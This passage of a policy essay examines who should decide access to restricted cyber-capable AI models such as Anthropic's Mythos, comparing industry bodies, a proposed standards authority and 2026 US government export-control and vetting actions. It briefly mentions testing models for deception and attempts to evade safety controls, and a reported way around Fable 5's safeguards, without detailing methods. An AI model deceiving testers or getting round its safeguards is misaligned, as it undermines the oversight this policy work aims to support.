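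However, the process is too slow for the first weeks of an emergency. A project that missed the January deadline couldn't apply until April or get a decision until June. In June, Anthropic expected a head start of six to twelve months, and even a twelve-week wait would use up between a quarter and a half of it. Admitting the wrong applicant could also give an attacker a working exploit, which is a more serious harm than losing the limited sum spent on a bad grant. An access programme would need identity and security checks that a grant programme can do without, as well as an appeal, which Alpha-Omega's guide doesn't describe.

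### Whether the foundation can speak for maintainers

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said in March that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams, because overworked maintainers needed help with the flood of AI-generated reports. He thought OpenSSF had people who could provide that help. He had also been sceptical of AI-written patches, but Zemlin reports that by April he was calling some of them "pretty good". His comments suggest that admission to a programme is worth most when it includes help with the work that follows.

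Both remarks reached the public through the foundation, whose best-known project is the Linux kernel, so they are weak evidence of what people outside the programme want. Someone who maintains a small software library in their spare time might care more about a free account and a way to apply without a company behind them. A shared body that wanted to represent maintainers would have to ask many more of them, including those Anthropic had turned down.

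The foundation's money also comes from companies with a stake in access decisions. In March, three weeks before Glasswing, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each of these makes advanced models, sells access to them through its cloud platform, or belongs to a company that does. Alpha-Omega lists the same seven backers, plus the bank Citi. The March grants equal nearly two years of Alpha-Omega's budget, although it shares them with OpenSSF.

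Since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete, none of them can easily dictate to a group they all fund, such as Alpha-Omega. Alpha-Omega could probably risk telling Anthropic that it had overlooked an important project. It would be in a weaker position on questions where all its large backers had the same interest, such as whether developers should pay for the repair work their models create.

The foundation can identify neglected open-source code that much of the internet depends on, but it has no special insight into which power company or hospital should get access first. It would be a good channel for allocating access to maintainers and a useful member of a larger body. Other sectors would need someone else to represent them.

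### Hall's plan for an industry-wide body

Andy Hall, an academic who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, wanted to turn Glasswing into a regulator for the whole industry. In *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, he described the partners as vetting the model before its public release. This overstated their role as judges, since they mainly used the model to find flaws. But he recognized the project's gaps: Anthropic led it, most of Anthropic's rivals were outside it, and the group couldn't block a model's launch.

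Hall looked at how other industries had regulated themselves and identified four conditions that make people more likely to trust the result. The first three are that independent experts do the assessing, companies that stay out face some consequence, and nearly everyone who matters takes part. The fourth is that an institution outside the industry, such as a regulator, an insurer or a court, backs up the body's judgements and gives them real weight.

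After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because a meltdown at any one plant would have turned the public against all of them. The industry's safety record improved markedly, although Hall concedes that nuclear power then stagnated in the United States for decades. AI developers face a similar risk, since an attack carried out with one company's model could bring restrictions on every company's models. But the utilities mostly served separate regions, so they could criticise one another frankly without losing customers, whereas Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers.

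Manufacturers needed a certificate from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private tester of product safety, because building codes, insurers and retailers relied on it. Hall suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could do for AI what the retailers did for UL. If all three cloud companies refused to carry a model without the new body's certificate, a developer would find it hard to stay out. This would meet his second condition at once, but all three were launch partners in Glasswing and make models of their own.

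The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. Hall cites FINRA as an example of the outside backstop.

The Oversight Board is a different kind of precedent because it rules on individual cases. It can overrule Meta on whether to take down particular content, and Meta has legally bound itself to accept the board's decisions. A security researcher whom Anthropic had refused access would find such a board more useful than a body that tests products. Hall's own criticism is that no other company has joined it. Access appeals would also be harder to hear in public than disputes about posts, since an applicant's evidence might include details of security flaws that haven't been fixed.

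Hall wanted the enlarged Glasswing to have its own board, money and procedures, so that OpenAI could join without submitting to a competitor. It would use standard tests that developers could prepare for and would not hold models back indefinitely. He also wanted it to cover more than cybersecurity, because he thought the public's deeper worry was that a few companies were making decisions that belonged to citizens and their governments.

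Little of this has happened. OpenAI runs its own programme and loses nothing by staying out of Anthropic's. A security company that can't get into either programme loses a great deal, so the pressure to take part falls almost entirely on users rather than developers. The government reviews applicants for the top tier, which provides some check, but it doesn't review whether Anthropic has followed its own rules.

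### How a voluntary promise could become enforceable

Hall doesn't expect Congress to pass a law soon, so he relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which already bans deceptive business practices. A company that publicly commits to a code of conduct and then breaks it may have deceived the public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against it.

Online advertisers built a system on this basis, working closely with the FTC. Companies that join the Digital Advertising Alliance must declare that they follow its principles, which allows the FTC to step in if they don't. The alliance has issued more than 120 compliance actions, and the FTC has cited the alliance's principles when bringing its own cases.

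A shared body for access could work the same way. It would publish its admission criteria and a deadline for decisions, and each developer would publicly promise to admit everyone the body approved, unless it had evidence of misuse. If a developer then refused an approved company because that company's scanning product competed with the developer's own, the developer would have broken its promise, and the FTC would have grounds to investigate.

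But the FTC could only hold a developer to its promises, and terms as loose as Anthropic's "sole discretion" leave little to enforce. A developer could also decline to join, or leave openly when the rules became inconvenient. A rejected applicant could complain to the FTC but couldn't bring a case under the Act, so enforcement would depend on officials having the time and will to act. The method would work best with narrow promises that outsiders can check, such as a date for a decision or a written reason for every refusal.

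### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to a conventional regulator on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. The body would set benchmarks and update them regularly, and any model that scored above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whether American or foreign, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

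The developer of a frontier model would give it to the body for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get around safety controls. Developers would help design the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

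Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for most of the shared body's work, because good testers and large amounts of computing are expensive. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He called the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a stronger agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

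The plan won support quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among its endorsers and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief adviser on AI, usually opposes technology regulation but preferred the plan to direct government regulation.

Critics pointed to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year it had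 this power, but SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, since its clients are law firms that work on securities disputes. Still, the case is closely relevant to access decisions because it concerns a self-regulator that had to single out particular firms in its own industry and didn't.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of companies' compliance and a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argued from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

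### From a supervised body to a private one

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the SEC would oversee the new body as it oversees FINRA.

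Officials then drafted an executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

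The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies planned a body without government oversight, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal supervision, as Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and they hadn't settled what enforcement powers SAFA would have. As of early December, they had not announced a launch.

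So the plan lacks outside oversight, the part of the FINRA model that its defenders could most easily point to. FINRA may be lenient, but it answers to the SEC. SAFA would answer to nobody outside the industry unless its members made public promises of the kind that the FTC can enforce.

### Testing a model and choosing its users

Neither Hassabis's body nor SAFA would decide who can use a model. As 李 describes the plans, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should also run tests itself, since a government centre already does some of this testing. These tasks concern how dangerous a model is and how well its developer behaves, so a hospital that wanted Mythos would still have to ask Anthropic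 for access.

In the mandatory version of Hassabis's plan, a model that fails the tests can't be deployed in the United States, but he doesn't explain whether giving it to 50 chosen organisations would count as deployment. If it did, the rule might have kept Mythos Preview from companies that needed it to repair their software. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the rule by calling its first few hundred customers partners. A standards body would need a third result, between passing and failing, that allowed release only to vetted users, and it would have to set minimum rules for the vetting.

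SAFA's plan to certify auditors could be more useful for access decisions than its testing. An auditor could check a sample of accepted and refused applications to see whether the developer had applied the same standards to each, paying particular attention to applicants that compete with the developer or one of its partners. The developer would still make each decision quickly, but somebody else would be able to see a pattern of favouritism. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) recommends independent standard-setting and auditing for AI safety in general, rather than a regulator under White House control.

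### The danger of a cartel

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He didn't dispute the need for rules, but asked who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Cohere competes with those labs, so it has its own interest in who writes the rules. Still, the early plans for SAFA partly support his complaint. Its members would help define which models count as frontier models, and some people in the industry worry that open-source developers would have little say in the standards. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be assessed in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later.

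The conflict would be more serious in a body that chose users. If Glasswing's partners had a vote on admissions, a start-up with a better security product than those of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would need approval from the companies it hoped to take customers from. A smaller bank might need JPMorganChase's approval. Even members acting in good faith could believe that a young company's security was too weak and never notice that they had judged established firms less strictly. Hall himself warns that a badly designed Glasswing could leave competitors begging for licences.

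American antitrust law is stricter about joint decisions than about a single company's. A single company can generally choose its customers, so Anthropic takes little legal risk when it turns somebody away. If several competitors agree not to supply a rival, courts may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 against the Associated Press, a news agency that newspapers own together, because its rules let members make it hard for their competitors to join. An access body whose members could vote against their rivals would raise a similar problem, particularly if there were no other way to get a Mythos-class model.

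The companies have asked for protection from antitrust law, but for a different purpose. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down AI development together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate attempt to provide one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests another way to organise safety talks between the companies. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

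An exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown might also protect a club that shut out its members' rivals, which is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow or do without one. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of contributors, and one position it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. A published security standard that applies to every applicant would have a fair chance of meeting that description, and a much better chance than a vote on whether to admit a named competitor.

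### Designs that would reduce the conflict

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), by three former officials and policy researchers, has the most detailed answers to these problems. Its advice is for a body that tests models, but much of it would also fit one that chooses users.

They start with how the body would be funded. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings lost the public's trust. FINRA tries to avoid a similar problem by giving public members a majority over industry members on its board. Even so, public members could acquire conflicts of interest over time, which the three call "composition drift". They would therefore divide the work and its funding. Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for writing the standards, while the companies would pay for shared testing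 equipment. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out the evaluations.

An access body could divide its work along similar lines. People with no stake in the market would write the admission criteria. Glasswing's partners would tell the body whose software they depend on, but they wouldn't see or vote on individual applications. The Linux Foundation could nominate maintainers under a public process like Alpha-Omega's. A small paid staff would decide on applications, and a separate panel would hear appeals. This would remove the start-up's problem with CrowdStrike and most of the resemblance to the Associated Press.

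The body would also need access to the model that the developer could not easily withdraw. Outside evaluators today usually depend on a developer's permission, which covers one release at a time and comes with a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues would have developers commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome finding. For a body that chose users, the equivalent would be a contract requiring the developer to admit approved applicants within a few days. The developer would still need the power to cut off a user in an emergency, but the contract could require it to explain each case to the body afterwards.

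Secrecy would be harder to arrange. A body with early access to every leading model would, in the three authors' view, be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. A register of who had access to those models, with details of each applicant's defences, would also attract them. The three authors propose three levels of disclosure for test results: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. For access decisions, the body could publish its criteria and the number of refusals while keeping applications confidential. Even this would be more open than Anthropic has been, since many of Glasswing's members are still unnamed.

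All this would take time to build, and there was no time in April. Closed groups that already share news of software flaws under embargo had years to develop their rules. A shared body could hardly have chosen the first partners, but one that started work in the summer might have been ready for the second or third round of admissions. Nguyen and colleagues think the industry can pay for and staff most of what is missing but can't supply its own neutral convener. They suggest a small coalition of research, civil-society and technical organisations, which would work out a design with the companies and the government.

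## The case for the United States government deciding

If the companies need a neutral convener, the US government is an obvious candidate. It could also make the access decisions itself, and it already makes some of them. Between April and December 2026, officials went from objecting to Anthropic's plans to reviewing individual applicants, without any new law from Congress. There are good reasons to give a government this role, and most of the objections concern how the US government took it on.

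### What a government can do that a developer can't

Choosing which infrastructure to protect first is a political judgement, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly. Congress can question officials in public, and courts can sometimes overrule them. A company that Anthropic turns away has no comparable recourse. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an OpenAI executive told Politico in June that no lab should decide "unilaterally". But the essay also warns that leading companies have much to gain from rules they help to write.

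A government also knows more about attackers. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of an attack while the attackers are still planning it. If the NSA discovered that a foreign intelligence service was preparing to break into American water companies, the government might be unable to tell Anthropic how it knew, but it could give water companies access to the model sooner.

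Public officials will have to deal with the consequences if an attack shuts down a city's water, so they have a reason to care about small organisations that a developer might overlook. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models "where appropriate". Anthropic's June criterion had put those organisations at a disadvantage because it favoured software with an enormous reach. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the extra services.

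The government's biggest advantage is its power over every American developer. It could set the same minimum checks for all of them, so that attackers couldn't turn to the least careful company. In June, officials got Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their newest models within two weeks of each other, which no private body could have done.

It is less clear that the agencies have enough skilled people for the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury, which also has a leading role under the order, knows banking but has little experience with AI. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as PYMNTS reported, that officials had neither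 prepared nor hired the necessary experts, and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based". Khan worked for the other party's administration, but the staff losses support his point.

### From an objection in April to a shutdown in June

The White House first tried to influence Glasswing's membership in late April, when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report citing an unnamed official, gives two reasons for the opposition. Officials worried about misuse, especially because a small group had already accessed the model without permission. They also thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model.

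Anthropic denied the second point. Its spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* and described the talks about new members as collaborative. Outsiders couldn't check either account. But if officials were worried about computing power, they had a conflict of interest, because the NSA was using Mythos and each new member might have left the agency with less computing power. The White House's opposition didn't last long. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had objected to.

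Trump signed the executive order the same day. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't require developers to get a license or permission before release. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would stifle innovation.

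The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe the period as a review before public release. The order sets no date for anyone else to get access, and it doesn't define "trusted partner". Just Security points out that officials and a developer could keep a model within a small group indefinitely, as long as both wanted to.

Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Since it couldn't sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

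Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this when a member of Congress asked him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. As a Glasswing partner, Amazon could well have noticed a real problem, but it was also a competitor, so an independent check mattered.

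Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It said it had looked at a demonstration and found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer could make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge who was right.

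The shutdown also hurt the people the restrictions were meant to help. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to reverse it. They complained that it had taken "the best models away from defenders", in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many of their companies were customers, but the complaint was valid, because when a government can act against every user at once, its mistakes can affect all of them.

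### How officials began to approve users

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For the first time, a defender needed approval from both the US government and Anthropic to use a Mythos model.

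The exemption restored the more dangerous version first, while Fable 5 stayed off for everyone. This makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than Anthropic's filters. The exemption also shows that nationality was a poor measure of risk, since the government accepted foreign engineers as soon as it approved their employer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organisations were American, which left even allied governments waiting.

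OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on the same day. It had shown officials the model in advance, and at their request it began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, describes these partners as vetted by the government, which implies a larger official role than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI said this sort of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", and Sam Altman called it "bad news".

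Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the change to Anthropic's security commitments. Lutnick gave a broader explanation, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Engineers can test for and fix a security flaw, whereas US interests could cover almost anything. On 8 July the administration also cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, Axios reported.

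The executive order had given agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished on time but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

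The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. It is reasonable to classify the test that measures a model's hacking ability, but harder to see why the procedure for becoming a trusted partner must be secret from the organisations that might apply.

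In October, Anthropic and the government began jointly reviewing new applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This may be the best use of the government's knowledge so far, because a public agency can check better than Anthropic can whether an applicant has permission to attack a power grid or a payment system. But a rejected applicant may not know whether the company or the government objected, and therefore whom to persuade.

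### The December dispute over cryptography

In early December the disagreement over who may run a model widened to include who may see the results. Anthropic and OpenAI had used their models to discover weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and had told the government. The New York Times reported that the NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026).

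In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They didn't announce a pause. US officials had urged organisations to replace older encryption faster.

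The NSA has a stronger claim to be involved when a flaw is in an encryption method than when it is in ordinary software. A company can often patch a program in days, but replacing a widely used encryption method takes years, and an attacker who knew of a weakness could read secrets the whole time. The agency also employs some of the few people who can judge how serious such a weakness is.

However, the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it alone knew of a weakness in a cryptographic method, it could exploit the weakness against foreign governments until someone else fixed it, while banks and hospitals kept relying on that method. An agency with that conflict of interest shouldn't decide alone who is told. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes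 slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A small group that included independent cryptographers and the people responsible for replacing the affected systems could keep a finding secret for a while without letting the NSA control when it is disclosed.

### The legal basis for each step

The government cited a specific statute for only two of these steps, the letters of 12 and 26 June. For the others, it relied on the president's general authority or simply made a request.

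| Step | Legal basis | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|
| April: opposition to about 70 new members | None reported | Very little, because Anthropic was under no order |
| 2 June: executive order | The president's general powers, with no particular statute | Whether an agency went beyond its powers; the order itself gives nobody a right to sue |
| 12 June: ban on foreign users | Export-control law | Probably only whether Commerce exceeded the law or violated the Constitution |
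| 26 June: exemption for approved organisations | The same export-control law | The same, although an organisation left out would have no published criteria to rely on |
| 26 June: limited start for GPT-5.6 | A request to OpenAI | Little, unless someone could prove that the request was really a threat |
| August: unpublished framework | The June order | For now, mainly whether the government may keep it secret |
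| October: joint review of the top tier | Probably the June order, which allows joint selection of partners | Little, because the applicant's dealings are with a private company |
| December: reported request to pause research | None reported | Little, unless the request becomes an order |

In its letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department used its power to privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department often uses this power to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never before used such a letter to cover every foreigner in the world.

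The letter rests on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. The firm thinks the public record gives some factual support for that worry, given what the models can do. But the regulation concerns named countries such as China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian lawyer.

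A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A foreign customer sends questions to a server and gets answers, but never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no underlying code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

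These are good arguments, but it might be hard to get a court to hear them. Someone who thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export controls from it. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, two of three judges held that the exemption made the Commerce Department's decisions under the 2018 law effectively unreviewable. The third judge objected that the new rules would escape proper oversight.

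A challenger would have to rely on narrower arguments. Lawfare, discussing Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, explains that a bar on judicial review doesn't protect an agency that acts wholly outside its statute, and that constitutional claims normally survive unless Congress clearly rules them out. Anthropic could have argued that the law doesn't cover remote access, or that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Arguing only that officials had misjudged the evidence would have been much harder. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, though *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) notes the Supreme Court's warning that such concerns "must not become a talisman".

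Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued because its staff in Canada had lost a model that its product depended on. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the directive exceeded the export-control law. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to undo. A short ban can therefore do a lot of damage and end before any judge rules on it.

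### Secrecy, favouritism and retaliation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that if selection is secret, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The example is hypothetical, but a party committee could plausibly apply. Russian hackers' theft of Democratic emails in 2016 showed that these committees need strong security tools. Officials could also refuse a committee for reasons that sounded purely technical.

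Favouritism could be much less dramatic than this. A company that wants early access has to guess what officials are looking for, and a good lobbyist may help it more than good security. Just Security reports that one law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up "competing for political favors" rather than for customers. This worry applies to any administration.

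Anthropic had particular reason to fear retaliation. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the government's measures against the company were unlawful retaliation and called them "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

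Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June directive was part of the same feud, which allies of the administration have denied. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model, though they had no comparable quarrel with that company, and this is evidence against the idea that the feud was the only motive. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice after its own. That difference could reflect the feud, or only that Fable 5 was already in public use when the concern arose. Publishing its reasons would have helped the government as much as anyone, because if it acted on good evidence, secrecy has made it look worse than it deserved.

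The order is also nominally voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with what followed. Anthropic had given the government an early look at Fable 5 and worked with it to reduce the risks, but still received the directive. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had predicted as soon as Trump signed the order that it would work as an involuntary approval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he says the events of June proved him right.

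Such a system may even give officials less information. A cyber-law expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if the tests might be wrong and the consequences so severe. Officials depend on a developer's cooperation to learn what a new model can do, and a developer in that position has an incentive to show them as little as it can.

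### A statute with criteria, reasons and appeals

These objections are much weaker against a public authority that Congress creates and defines than against power that officials exercise in secret and without clear legal limits. Even Anthropic, on the day of the shutdown, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it, and perhaps Congress could overturn it. The Brennan Center says that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority for the job.

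A good statute would set separate rules for restricting a model and for choosing who may use it. It could keep the test for restricting a model classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a restriction. For choosing users, it could name the groups that should come first, such as maintainers of widely used open-source code and operators of essential services, and set the evidence each must provide. The government could then tell a developer that hospitals were under attack without picking one hospital over another. Anyone the government refused would get a written reason by a fixed date and could appeal, first to officials who had not made the original decision and then to a court.

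In an emergency, Commerce might still have to stop access within hours, and a statute could let it do so for a short period. To extend the ban, it would have to give the developer its evidence and persuade a judge, who can examine classified material in private. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have formally answered the claim about Fable 5, and Legion would have known when the ban would end or go before a judge. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and nobody affected knew in advance how long they would last.

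Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also defended his bureau's practice of sending such letters without the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications can require. The speed of that practice is a good reason to let officials act before they justify a decision, but not to excuse them from justifying it soon afterwards.

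On 10 June, two days before the directive, Dario Amodei called for a more permanent system modelled on aviation regulation. According to Just Security's summary, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

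Amodei was writing about testing models, but the comparison is also useful for choosing users. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses pilots and airlines according to published requirements, and a pilot it refuses can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. A licence for using Mythos-class models could work in much the same way. But early access is scarce, unlike pilot licences, so an authority might have to rank applicants who all meet the standard.

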